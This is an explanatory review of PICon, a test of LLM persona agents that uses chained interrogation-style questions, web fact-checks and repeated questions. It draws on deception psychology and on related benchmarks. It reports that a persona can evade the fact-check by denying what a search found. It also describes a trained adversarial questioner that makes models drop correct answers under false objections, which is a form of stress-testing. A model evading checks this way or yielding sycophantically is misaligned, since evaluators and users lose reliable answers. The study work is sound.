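# Testing the factual consistency of AI personas by chained questioning and fact-checking

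## Persona-conditioned models and three kinds of consistency

A persona agent is a language model that answers questions as a particular real or invented person, such as a 58-year-old patient with chest pain or a shopper with two children and a tight budget. Researchers and companies use persona agents in place of human participants, who are slow to recruit and expensive to pay. Whether the answers can be trusted depends partly on whether the persona contradicts itself and whether the places, employers and degrees it mentions exist. One way to find out is to question the persona at length, build each question on the previous answer, and check the answers against outside evidence. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a university in South Korea, describe the most fully worked-out test of this kind.

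### How a model gets a persona

The simplest way to give a model a persona is through a prompt. Whoever runs the model writes a description of the person, called the profile, and places it before the conversation with an instruction to answer as that person. Some profiles contain only five or six demographic facts, while others are far longer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests "digital twins", models that each imitate one real person. The prompt for each twin contains that person's answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Prompting does not change the model itself, so the persona lasts only while the profile is in the prompt.

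A second method, retrieval, keeps the biographical material in a store outside the model. For each question, the system looks up the passages that seem relevant and adds only those to the prompt. An early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which each simulated inhabitant of a small town, Smallville, had a "memory stream", a running record of their experiences. To answer a question such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?", the agent first had to retrieve its plans. Retrieval allows a long biography, but an answer can go wrong if the lookup misses the passage that matters.

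The third method, fine-tuning, trains the model further. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a patient, a student and a chat partner. A second language model judged whether each line from the simulated person was consistent, and the training rewarded lines that passed. By the judge's scores, this cut inconsistency by more than 55%. The trained models still received a background description in their prompts, so the methods are often combined.

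No profile covers a whole life. If someone asks a persona which street its school is on, and the profile does not include the street, the model has to decline or make something up. Kim and colleagues found that personas questioned closely on a single topic made up details that were not in their profiles, then contradicted those details when the questioner came back to them. Assigning a role seems to add only a little to this tendency. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran the same tasks with and without an expert role. With the role, scores for avoiding unsupported names, citations and statistics fell in six of eight models, by less than 2.5 percentage points.

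### Why people use them

Medical schools hire actors, called standardized patients, so that students can practise taking a patient's history. Training the actors costs a good deal, managing them takes work, and two actors rarely perform a case the same way. For these reasons, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried simulated patients in *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking*. Each patient was a language model with a prompt and a written set of case facts. Third-year students questioned these patients in their spare time, with a new case each week for eleven weeks. In a final examination with real actors, forty students who had practised this way averaged 87.71 points out of 100, against 83.74 for forty similar students who had not. The students chose whether to take part, and the software also gave them feedback after every session, so the simulated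 patients may not account for all of the four-point difference.

Simulated people appeal to social scientists because they offer a way to try out a questionnaire or an intervention before paying for a human sample. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, since revised with newer models, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An automated interviewer talked to each person for about two hours. The researchers then gave a model the transcript and the person's answers to other survey questions, and asked it to predict their replies to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The predictions matched the real replies 72.8% of the time. With demographic facts alone, they matched 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from giving everybody the most common answer.

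One commercial use of persona-conditioned models is product testing. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by researchers at the consultancy PyMC Labs and at Colgate-Palmolive. They had simulated consumers judge the products from 57 earlier surveys, for which they held 9,300 human responses. The prompt gave the model a consumer's demographic attributes and showed it the product concept. The model wrote a short statement about whether it would buy the product, and software converted the statement to a five-point scale. The correlation between the simulated and human average ratings per product was about 90% of the correlation between two random halves of the human panels. When the researchers removed the demographic attributes from one model's prompts, its figure fell from 92% to 50%.

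### The three definitions

Kim and colleagues use "consistency" for the absence of contradiction in what a persona asserts, and they divide it into three kinds.

Internal consistency means that a persona's statements do not contradict each other. For example, a simulated patient is internally inconsistent if it denies having any drug allergies and later describes a severe reaction to penicillin.

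A persona is externally consistent when its factual claims do not conflict with the real world. For example, a simulated student is externally inconsistent if it names a real university and a major that the university does not offer.

Retest consistency is agreement between answers to the same question asked twice. A simulated user lacks it if they give one age at the start of a conversation and a quite different one at the end.

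A persona can do well on one of these and badly on another. The student may name the same non-existent major every time, which is consistent internally and on retest but fails a fact-check. A persona may also contradict itself by claiming two different companies as its only employer ever, even though a web search finds nothing wrong with either company. Retest consistency overlaps with internal consistency, since two different ages contradict each other. It is still worth measuring separately because repeating a question guarantees two answers to compare, while in an ordinary conversation the year of birth may come up only once.

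Kim and colleagues hold that each type of failure independently undermines confidence in findings from the simulation. That seems right for the simulated patient, who has to stay consistent through a long series of questions from a student trying to make a diagnosis. It is less obvious for the simulated shopper. Maier and colleagues obtained useful rankings from personas that consisted of a few demographic attributes. Such a persona would have to invent nearly everything if asked about its employer or its street, but these questions didn't come up because the task was one judgment about one product.

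### What the definitions leave out

Abdulhai and colleagues measure fidelity to the profile separately from self-contradiction. Their "prompt-to-line" score compares each line with the profile. Their "line-to-line" score compares it with every earlier line, and a conflict with any of them counts as a failure. Suppose a profile describes a nurse and doesn't mention siblings. A persona that claims throughout to be a pilot is unfaithful to the profile but never contradicts itself. If the persona instead mentions a brother and later calls itself an only child, it contradicts itself without conflicting with the profile.

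PICon, the test that Kim and colleagues built, uses only a persona's answers, not its profile. It can therefore test commercial services such as Character.ai, which do not publish their profiles, and it relies on the same information that customers have. However, a persona can consistently play someone other than the person in its profile without lowering its score.

A persona can show all three kinds of consistency and still misrepresent a real individual. To judge whether a digital twin answers as its original would, a researcher needs the original's own answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset of such answers from over 2,000 people and reports that twins built from it predicted their originals' answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own. People are an imperfect standard, since the participants of Park and colleagues gave the same General Social Survey answers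 only 79.5% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Opinions can change, which is a good reason to test consistency with questions about fixed facts, such as year of birth.

PICon does not compare a persona with a real person, even when the persona imitates one. Some of the personas that Kim and colleagues tested imitate well-known public figures, and a web search could have checked claims about their lives. But the researchers leave out speaker-centric claims (claims about the persona's own life, such as "I worked there") for every persona. A simulated politician can therefore name a university that the real politician never attended, and the error won't count against its external consistency as long as the university exists.

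Other researchers use "consistency" to refer to style or personality. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned five models personas such as an introvert, a nurse or a person on the economic left. They measured whether the models expressed the same trait across surveys, essays, social media posts and short chats. The models expressed occupation and happiness more consistently than political stance. Kim and colleagues exclude style and personality from their test. They point out that people change their tone with the setting, and that an extrovert who prefers to stay at home has not contradicted herself.

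The exclusion makes verdicts clearer, but it leaves some serious failures untested. Abdulhai and colleagues mention simulated patients with depression who turn cheerful after a single exchange. For a trainee therapist, that is probably a worse defect than a patient who gets the name of a clinic wrong, and a check for factual contradictions could easily miss it.

### How an invented life can be wrong about the world

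An invented persona can still be fact-checked where it refers to the real world. John Searle drew a similar distinction for novels in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). He argued that an author who writes about Sherlock Holmes only pretends to refer to someone, but really does refer to London and Baker Street. His test for telling the two apart is "what counts as a mistake". Conan Doyle made no mistake if Dr Watson never existed, but he did make one if Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route.

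The same division applies to a persona's answers. "I studied at the University of Oslo" combines an invented student with a real university. Everyone involved knows the persona is a simulation, so it is not an error that no such person ever studied there. However, the statement "The University of Oslo is in Bergen" is false no matter who makes it.

According to Searle, how closely a story must follow the facts depends on its genre. For example, a traveller may reach an invisible planet in a microsecond in science fiction, but not in a Sherlock Holmes story. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction by testing only personas with a real-world setting and excluding characters from films and novels.

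The comparison with novels has two weak points. First, Searle distinguishes fiction from assertion by the author's intentions, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. This matters less because people who offer a persona as a substitute for a human participant have already accepted the convention that its answers should be ones a real participant could have given. Second, a realistic novelist may put an invented pub on a real street, and few readers would call it a mistake. A test that counts the pub as an error is stricter with personas than readers are with novels. That strictness is defensible for a stand-in, since a real participant who names a local pub normally names one that exists.

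### The test in outline

PICon, which borrows its structure from interrogation practice, begins with ten demographic questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and living conditions, on topics such as year of birth, education, occupation, children and religion. A language model (GPT-5) then asks forty chained questions, each based on what the persona's earlier answers imply. After each of these fifty answers, a second model (GPT-5.1) picks out named things such as schools, firms and towns, and writes self-contained claims about them. The questioning model searches the web for evidence on those claims and asks the persona to confirm that the search found the thing it meant. PICon then repeats the ten opening questions in the same conversation. Finally, a third model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) checks the full transcript for contradictions, claims that the evidence refutes,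 and repeated questions that received different answers. The scores for internal and external consistency also account for how often the persona gave a real answer and how often it said anything that a search could check. Kim and colleagues tested eight groups of personas and 63 human participants this way, and no persona group matched the humans overall.

A small example illustrates the steps. The persona, "Dana", and the answers are invented and do not come from any study or model.

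- (A1) "I was born in 1984."
- (A2) "I teach chemistry at a high school in Pittsburgh."
- (A3) "I started university at eighteen."
- (A4) "I graduated from the University of Pittsburgh in 2001 with a degree in Chemical Pedagogy."
- (A5) "On Saturdays I eat at Marlow's Diner, round the corner."
- (A6) "I'd rather not say."

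## What interviews with people show about fabrication and contradiction

PICon is based on the claim that sustained, structured questioning will expose contradictions in a person's false identity, however elaborate it is. Kim and colleagues take this claim from police interrogation and apply it to persona agents. Psychologists have tested a similar claim in dozens of experiments on lying, and their results support only part of it.

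### Three principles from the secret police

The source is a report by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on the interrogation techniques of the ÁVH, the secret police of Communist Hungary. The agency wrote it in 1954 and released it in 2009. Kim and colleagues draw three principles from it for detecting a fabricated identity:

- Ask about the details of the person's life, with follow-up questions that connect logically.
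- Confront the person with facts obtained from elsewhere.
- Make the person recount the same events repeatedly.

These became PICon's chained questions, web searches and repeated opening questions.

Two American doctors, Hinkle and Wolff (1956), described much the same practices in the Soviet Union, whose state police were the model for other Communist countries, in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*. Interrogators usually began by going through the prisoner's entire life. They made the prisoner repeat the account again and again, and they could compare it with police files. Hinkle and Wolff thought that a prisoner who was hiding something could hardly avoid inconsistencies in such a long and detailed account.

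PICon adopts this reasoning without the coercion. Soviet interrogators deprived prisoners of sleep and made them stand for hours or days. The CIA's *Hungarian Political Police Torture Methods* (1951), which the agency marked as unevaluated, contains allegations of beatings and electric shocks.

The history is weak evidence for the premise. The interrogators assumed from the start that the prisoner was guilty, and they took discrepancies as signs of lying. Hinkle and Wolff also note that prisoners confessed to crimes that had never happened. A procedure that finds nearly everyone guilty cannot show whether contradictions separate false accounts from true ones. Testing that requires questioning liars and truth-tellers in the same way and comparing the results.

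### How often liars contradict themselves

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 257 results from 52 studies of this kind, with about 4,370 participants, in four meta-analyses. It reports the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller in standard deviations, written as g. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The table also expresses g as the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller. This chance is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, assuming that both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width. A value of 50% would mean that consistency does not help distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

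| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that the liar is less consistent | Nearest PICon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% | Internal consistency |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% | Retest consistency |
| Statements by different people about one event | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% | None |
| A statement and independent evidence | 1.38 | 84% | External consistency |

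The result for details within one statement is fragile because it comes mainly from a few outright contradictions, and the data are only about twice as likely if liars and truth-tellers differ as if they don't. For two statements by the same person, the data are nearly ten times as likely if liars and truth-tellers don't differ as if they do.

One explanation, from the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall, is that liars memorize and repeat their story because they know they have to keep it straight, while truth-tellers rely on memory, which rebuilds an event each time and so drops some details and adds others. In a 2002 experiment, Granhag and Strömwall showed participants a staged violent incident, told half of them to lie to protect the attackers, and interviewed everyone three times over eleven days. They found no direct contradictions in the statements they coded, and liars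 and truth-tellers repeated and omitted details at similar rates. Willem Wagenaar and A. Dalderop had earlier sent six pairs of people to a zoo and asked six other pairs to invent a visit. In separate interviews, partners who had invented their visit agreed with each other more than partners who had gone. This is the opposite of what most people would expect, though twelve pairs is a tiny sample.

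In Kim and colleagues' own data, too, many of the fabricated identities contradicted themselves less often than real people did. The human participants, who answered as themselves, had an average non-contradiction rate of 0.94, or about three answers in a fifty-question session that conflicted with something said earlier. Five of the eight persona groups had higher rates, although some of them gave far fewer real answers.

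This doesn't make contradictions harmless in a persona. A detective wants to know whether an account is false, but anyone testing a persona already knows that it is and wants to know whether it is consistent enough to use. A simulated patient's contradictions will mislead a student, even if real patients sometimes contradict themselves. The human results do change the standard, because a score below 1 is normal for a person and a score near 1 doesn't show that a persona resembles a person.

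### Questions that a liar has not prepared for

Liars can only rehearse answers to questions they expect. Aldert Vrij and colleagues used this in an experiment published in 2009. Some pairs of participants had lunch together, while others made up a story that they had. An interviewer then questioned each person alone. The lying pairs agreed with each other as well as the honest pairs did on predictable questions, such as what they did in the restaurant, but contradicted each other more than the honest pairs on unexpected ones, such as who finished eating first.

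Changing the format can have a similar effect. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Leins and colleagues, some participants carried out tasks in a room, and others only claimed to have done so. Each person reported the room's contents twice, each time in words or as a sketch. Liars were less consistent than truth-tellers overall, and the gap was wider when the two reports were in different formats. Leins and colleagues reason that someone who has seen a room can describe it in many ways, while someone who has only imagined it has less to draw on. However, the differences between liars and truth-tellers in this line of research were mostly small to medium, even with unexpected questions.

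A trial at major European airports produced far more striking figures. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) describes a method of screening passengers through conversation. The security agent first builds rapport and observes how the passenger normally behaves. The agent then asks open questions that are hard to predict, which commit the passenger to an account, and tests that account with probing questions. For example, a passenger posing as a chemistry teacher from Pittsburgh would expect to be asked where she works, but perhaps not how she gets there. After three rounds of questioning and testing, the agent either clears the passenger or selects them for further checks.

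The trial was randomized and double-blind, with 200 participants for each method. The deceptive passengers made up their own cover stories. Agents who used the new method caught 63.4% of them in January 2012 and 74.1% that June. Agents who followed the existing practice of looking for suspicious behaviour caught 2.7% in January and none in June. The journal article, *Finding a needle in a haystack*, reports overall rates of 66% for the new method and less than 5% for the existing one.

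This is the best evidence from people that follow-up questions can expose a false account, because it comes from working airports where few passengers were lying. It doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, though, because the agents also watched for changes in behaviour as the conversation went on, which nobody can do with a persona that only produces text. The existing practice also performed very poorly, so it was easy to improve on. Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company, so a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable.

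### Evidence and checkable details

In the meta-analyses, conflict between a statement and independent evidence shows by far the largest effect. Its size depends on when the interviewer reveals the evidence, as Maria Hartwig and colleagues showed in 2005 with a mock theft. Some participants stole a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop. Others only moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so they had an innocent reason for leaving fingerprints on it. A week later, an interviewer accused all of them of theft. Liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did when the interviewer held it back until the end, but when the interviewer presented it first, they fitted their stories to it and were as consistent with it as truth-tellers.

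Hartwig and colleagues developed this into a technique called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer asks about every possible innocent explanation for the evidence before disclosing it. In a 2006 experiment, 41 police trainees who had learned the technique correctly judged whether a suspect was lying 85% of the time, compared with 56%, close to guessing, for 41 who had not. Later work supports the basic finding. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz, 2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones do. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* also reports that this difference is larger when the evidence is disclosed late or gradually than when it is disclosed early.

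The form of the question matters too. In a 2011 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues compared specific, closed questions with an open invitation to tell the story. The closed questions produced the widest gap between liars and truth-tellers, probably because a suspect who tells the story freely can leave out whatever the evidence might contradict. Some of PICon's questions are very specific, such as one asking a simulated professor for the exact code of a course taught last semester.

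Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij have argued that liars want to give plenty of detail, because detail sounds honest, but fear that an investigator will check it. They therefore prefer details that nobody can verify, such as "I walked around the park for an hour" rather than "I paid by card at the café next to the gate". Because a lack of checkable details is informative, Nahari and Vrij count the checkable details in a statement, whether or not anyone goes on to check them.

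In nearly all the laboratory work, the participants are mostly students who lie about trivial crimes because an experimenter told them to. This is a serious problem when applying the results to murder suspects, but it matters less for persona agents, which also play a part because someone instructed them to.

### What carries over to a language model

Much of the psychology of lying does not apply to AI personas. Several interviewing techniques rely on lying being hard work, because the liar has to invent a story, suppress the truth and watch the interviewer's reactions at the same time. A language model has no truth about itself to suppress in this sense, no intent to deceive and no fear of exposure.

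A human liar also has to remember what they said an hour ago, while a model normally has the whole transcript in its context, the text it can draw on when it writes the next answer. It can pass a retest by copying its earlier answers. Making a persona recount the same facts should therefore be the weakest of the three principles, as it already seems to be with people. Yet some personas failed even this test. Kim and colleagues report a birth year that changed from 1999 to 1944 while the first answer was still in the context. A human liar would be unlikely to make that mistake. This suggests that the model does not reliably use its own earlier answers, a problem that has little to do with how human liars get caught.

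The need to invent does carry over to personas. A persona's profile is like a liar's prepared story, and when a question goes beyond it, the model has to make up an answer that fits everything it has said so far. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, any of which could conflict, and conflicts can also involve three or more answers. A real person's answers mostly fit together without effort because they describe one life, but a model has to keep its invented answers consistent. This is a good reason to expect chained questions to find contradictions that a standard questionnaire would miss. But it is based on how models produce answers, and the human experiments support it only by analogy. The lunch experiment compared two people's stories and the room experiment compared words with drawings, while PICon looks for contradictions within one written conversation.

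A persona that mentions "a diner near my flat" leaves as little to check as a cautious suspect does, whatever the reason for the vagueness. PICon uses coverage to lower the external consistency score of such a persona.

The large effect for independent evidence, 1.38, can't establish that external checks like PICon's are the most useful part of a persona test, although they may well be. In experiments like Hartwig's, the evidence concerns what the suspect did, such as touching a briefcase. PICon leaves out such speaker-centric claims and checks claims about things like universities, which a human liar would usually get right by naming a real one. Suspects contradict the evidence because they have something to deny, whereas a persona that names a non-existent degree has simply produced a plausible name.

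The advice about timing applies more directly to PICon, which searches for evidence only after the persona has answered, so the persona cannot fit its first answer to the search results. However, if the persona then denies that the search found what it meant, PICon drops the claim from the fact-check. A persona that made up the claim could use this denial to avoid the check, as a guilty suspect might.

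## How chained questioning works, and how it differs from earlier tests

Chained questioning draws the next question from the persona's own earlier answers, whereas other tests of persona agents draw it from a fixed list, the topic of conversation or a task that the persona wants help with. The table shows how each kind of test might continue after Dana, the invented persona from the first section, says "I teach chemistry at a high school in Pittsburgh" (answer A2).

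| Source of the next question | Possible next question | Errors it tends to expose |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list | "How old are you?" | Wrong answers about facts in the profile |
| The topic | "What do you enjoy about teaching?" | Contradictions that happen to come up |
| A task, with the profile as the standard for judging | "Which unit should the lesson plan cover?" | Departures from the profile |
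| The persona's own answers | "Name the high school where you teach chemistry." | Conflicts among details that the persona made up |

Kim and colleagues argue that questions with no logical link, or with only a topic in common, produce superficially consistent answers and never rigorously test the persona.

### Fixed questions

*PersonaGym* (Samuel et al., 2025) tested ten models on 200 personas with 10,000 questions. The questions suit each persona but do not depend on its answers. *PsyAgent* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes a ready-made file of questions for every persona. InCharacter, another widely cited test, turns psychological questionnaires into an interview and has a language model convert the answers to ratings.

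Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025), in *Know Thyself*, wrote questions that would fit any persona, 104 about the persona itself and 55 about a subject such as air travel. On the questions about name, age and gender, some of which required a little reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 78.6% and the much smaller Gemma 59.4%. The answers followed from the profile, so even GPT-4o often failed to use information in its prompt.

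A fixed list of questions takes little work to run and makes results easy to compare, but a persona seldom has to account for something it made up earlier. If Dana invents a school, no later question will mention it.

Fixed questions can still test whether a persona is consistent with itself. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Chinese company Tencent that compares a persona's description of itself with its later choices. The persona first rates itself on 18 statements that cover six traits, such as assertiveness and creative imagination. It does this five times, with the statements in a different order each time, and the method uses the median of the five ratings. The persona then chooses among options in 30 situations, where each option has a preset score. It also writes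 free answers to 18 further prompts, and a language model scores them.

The result is the correlation between the self-ratings and the behaviour scores across the six traits. For 75 public figures and fictional characters, the average correlation ranged from 0.74 for personas built from raw dialogue to 0.92 for personas whose prompts stated their traits. Correlation doesn't reflect the overall level of the ratings, so a persona that rates itself a point too high on every trait can still score a perfect 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, which was lower.

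Like PICon, this method needs neither the profile nor information about a real person, but it also measures traits, which PICon does not. Zhang and colleagues argue that checks on names, occupations and stated facts establish only "a stable surface profile". Checking traits alone is also not enough, because a persona whose choices match its self-ratings perfectly could still name three different employers.

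### Open conversation and comparison with the profile

Other researchers let the persona talk freely and look for contradictions afterwards, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their line-to-line score. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of evaluation as checking "isolated pairs", which is a little unfair because the judging model sees everything the persona has said so far. The bigger weakness is that the conversation partner may not ask the questions that would expose a contradiction. If it has no reason to ask Dana where she works, researchers will probably never find out that she would give two different answers.

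In tests of AI assistants, a persona agent often plays the customer or patient who needs help. The assistant asks questions to complete its task, and a language model judge later compares the transcript with the persona's profile. According to *Back in Style* (2026), such judgments remain the main evidence that a simulated user is faithful to its persona.

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a private card with their needs, their habits and the facts they could reveal. An auditing model checked whether the user followed the card and kept to the facts. On average across five areas, including mathematics tutoring and customer service, 95.7% of conversations passed. That is reassuring for a benchmark meant to compare assistants, but it is weak evidence about invented details, because an assistant helping to plan a trip rarely asks about a user's school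 or employer.

The scoring in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) has a similar limit. A judge labels each of a user's criteria for good work as enacted, violated or not triggered, and the score leaves out those not triggered. A simulated user can therefore score well in a conversation that triggered few of the criteria.

### Earlier tests that used the answers

Before PICon, *Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also took its questions from a chatbot's own answers. Two chatbots talked to each other while software inserted questions for one of them. The software picked a name or another specific item from that chatbot's latest message and wrote a question with that item as the answer. After "I would love to visit New York next year", it might ask "Where would you like to visit next year?" Another model then compared the reply with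 the original message. By this measure, the chatbots Blender and Plato contradicted themselves on about 43% and 25% of these questions, respectively. Three experts who tried by hand to make the chatbots contradict themselves also rated Blender the least consistent and Plato the most.

Li and colleagues report that the inserted questions brought out more contradictions than natural conversation did. This supports referring back to earlier answers, at least for the chatbots of 2021. However, the chatbot only had to repeat itself to answer each question. A chained question requires new information that fits the earlier answer, so the chatbot can't answer it just by copying what it said before.

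In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues came closer to chaining by having one language model cross-examine another. The examiner asked follow-up questions about a factual claim, and inconsistent answers counted as a sign that the claim was false. The claims were about general knowledge, so the examined model did not have to keep a life story consistent.

### How PICon's questioner works

PICon's questioner is a language model with a long prompt. The prompt casts it as an interrogator from the Hungarian secret police and tells it to assume that the subject's identity is fabricated. Before each question, the model receives the conversation so far. Its main instructions amount to five steps:

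1. Find something that must have a name. Someone with a job has an employer, and someone with a degree has a university.
2. Ask for one detail after another about it. For a job, the prompt suggests the company, then the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the commute. A chain should run for five to ten questions.
3. Follow up suspicious wording at once. If the persona says "probably" or offers two alternatives, demand an exact answer. If it mentions "my profile", ask who prepared its background documentation.
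4. Change the subject when the answers dry up, which means after five or more questions or two replies of "I don't know".
5. Return to old claims later, in different words and in the middle of another topic.

Each question can have at most fifteen words, and most are commands that begin with "State the" or "Name the". The questioner must not ask why or reveal that it has noticed a contradiction. A persona alerted to the contradiction could explain it away or adjust its later answers.

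After Dana's A2, the questioner could continue like this, with one question per turn:

- "Name the high school where you teach chemistry."
- "State the street that school is on."
- "Name the transit stop you use to get there."

The first question asks for a name that A2 implies but leaves out, and the other two build on the answer. If Dana names a real school, a web search can check the street. If she later says she drives to work every day, that may contradict what she said about the transit stop.

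With forty questions and five to ten in each chain, a session has room for roughly four to eight chains. Some questions will be hard to check against outside evidence. The prompt forbids anything unverifiable, yet one of its sample chains goes from the company to the manager, the floor, the position of the desk and the view from the window. A web search can hardly confirm the view from Dana's desk, but her answer can still contradict something else she says.

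The treatment of hedging is also questionable. Truthful people often say "probably" because they do not remember exactly, and pressing them may produce guesses that conflict. Kim and colleagues questioned their human participants in the same way, so the human scores should include some such contradictions, which makes the comparison between people and personas fairer.

### How Kim and colleagues chose the questioner

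Kim and colleagues considered 11 models for the role of questioner. They took 15 consecutive turns from each of four conversation logs with the same persona and compared the models two at a time, which gave 220 comparisons. Five annotators judged each comparison, and the majority vote decided the winner. GPT-5 won 67.6% of its comparisons, not counting ties, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63.3%. Llama 4 Scout came last with 15.2%.

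GPT-5's lead over Claude is small. If the 220 pairs were spread evenly, each model took part in 40 comparisons, so changing two verdicts could have reversed the order. More importantly, the annotators judged which model's questions followed the prompt better, not which model uncovered more contradictions. A model that followed the prompt less closely might have uncovered more.

The choice of questioner model probably affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced all three of PICon's models with open-source ones, the overall pattern stayed broadly the same, but the scores shifted. Because all three models changed at once, it is unclear how much of the shift came from the questioner. Until someone separates these effects, PICon scores are comparable only when the same models do the questioning and judging.

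### Why chaining should find more contradictions

In a chain of questions, each later answer has to be consistent with the details the persona has already invented. Once Dana has named a school, for example, the street, commute and colleagues she describes all have to fit it.

Any advantage of chaining over a fixed list of the same length must come from having more pairs of answers about the same thing, since the total number of pairs depends only on length. An answer about Dana's school and an answer about her favourite food are unlikely to conflict whatever she says. If the forty questions form five chains of eight, each chain contains 28 pairs of answers about the same school, employer or home, which makes 140 in total. A list of forty unrelated questions contains none. Chains also leave more room for multi-hop contradictions, in which three or more statements conflict although no two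 of them do.

An experiment with an older model supports part of this reasoning. In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) asked BART-base, a small language model, about facts from its profile and facts that came up only in the conversation. On questions that needed more than a yes or no, it scored 0.86 for profile facts and 0.35 for conversation facts. The conversation questions were not much harder, since the model scored 0.93 on profile questions and 0.90 on conversation questions when it received only the relevant fact. The gap came largely from the fact's position and how clearly it was stated. When the researchers moved the conversation facts to the start of the profile and wrote them as plain statements, the score on those questions rose from 0.35 to 0.79.

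The details that a persona invents appear only in the conversation, so one would expect it to be inconsistent about them. But BART-base has 140 million parameters, and in this experiment it saw at most the last six messages. The models behind current personas are far larger and can usually draw on the whole transcript.

Chaining may also prevent some contradictions, because a follow-up question often repeats part of the previous answer, such as the name of Dana's school. Asking about an earlier claim in new words, after several questions about something else, is a harder test because the question doesn't repeat the earlier answer.

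### Whether it does find more

Kim and colleagues report no experiment comparing chained questions with independent or topically linked ones on the same personas. They point instead to two groups of fine-tuned personas, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, which did well in their developers' own evaluations but have the lowest internal consistency scores under PICon. Consistent LLM, from Abdulhai and colleagues, scored low because only 20% of its replies were substantive, not because it contradicted itself. Its non-contradiction rate is 0.96, slightly above the human average.

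OpenCharacter contradicted itself often, with a non-contradiction rate of 0.54. But its developers' evaluation differed from PICon in other ways besides chaining, and the format of a test can change the result a lot. When Bhat and colleagues offered a choice of answers instead of asking directly, the accuracy of one model, Mixtral, rose from 39% to 75%. Reusens and colleagues found that personas express their traits more consistently when the task is more structured.

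Kim and colleagues also varied session length, and in most cases internal consistency fell slightly as sessions grew longer. A small decline would follow from the argument about pairs. If every pair of answers had the same small chance p of conflicting, the share of answers that conflict with an earlier one would be about pn/2 after n answers, so it would double when the number of answers doubled. A persona with a non-contradiction rate of 0.94 after fifty questions would have had a rate of about 0.97 after twenty-five. However, a fixed list of questions could produce the same decline. Kim and colleagues instead suggest that consistency falls because a long conversation takes up much of the text that a model can handle at once.

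The closest thing to a controlled comparison of fixed and adaptive tests is *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used both on the same models but did not involve personas. Its self-affirmation task checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly objects to it. Its inference memory task checks whether a model ignores a preference, such as a dietary restriction, that the user mentioned earlier. The fixed tests came from existing benchmarks. For the adaptive tests, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write messages that made a particular target model fail. They also tried prompting the small model without this training.

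The table gives the percentage of tests that the target model failed. The trained questioner's figures come from the version that wrote two messages in a row.

| Target model | Self-affirmation: fixed | Self-affirmation: prompted | Self-affirmation: trained | Inference memory: fixed | Inference memory: prompted | Inference memory: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6 | 2.7 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
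| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 2.7 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 16.2 |

On self-affirmation, the fixed test found almost no failures in the four newer models, while the trained questioner made them fail in 21% to 52% of cases. A model can evidently pass a fixed test and still have the fault the test is meant to find. On inference memory, the fixed test found more failures than the trained questioner in three of the five models, but it had only 20 cases, so a 40% failure rate means eight failures.

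This supports PICon less than it may seem to. PICon's questioner reads the persona's answers, but it has not been trained to defeat that persona. Huang and colleagues describe this type of questioner but did not test one. Their closest equivalent, the prompted model, did about as badly as the fixed test on the newer models in the self-affirmation task. The high failure rates came from questioners trained on a few thousand exchanges with the target. On self-affirmation, that training mostly taught the questioner one tactic, insisting that the model's last answer was wrong. PICon's questioner is not allowed to confront the persona in this way.

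Longer sequences of questions did not always help either. In another experiment on self-affirmation with the Mistral model, the success rate fell as the questioner's messages increased from one to three. Huang and colleagues suspect that longer sequences are harder to learn, so the result may not apply to an untrained questioner.

### The missing experiment

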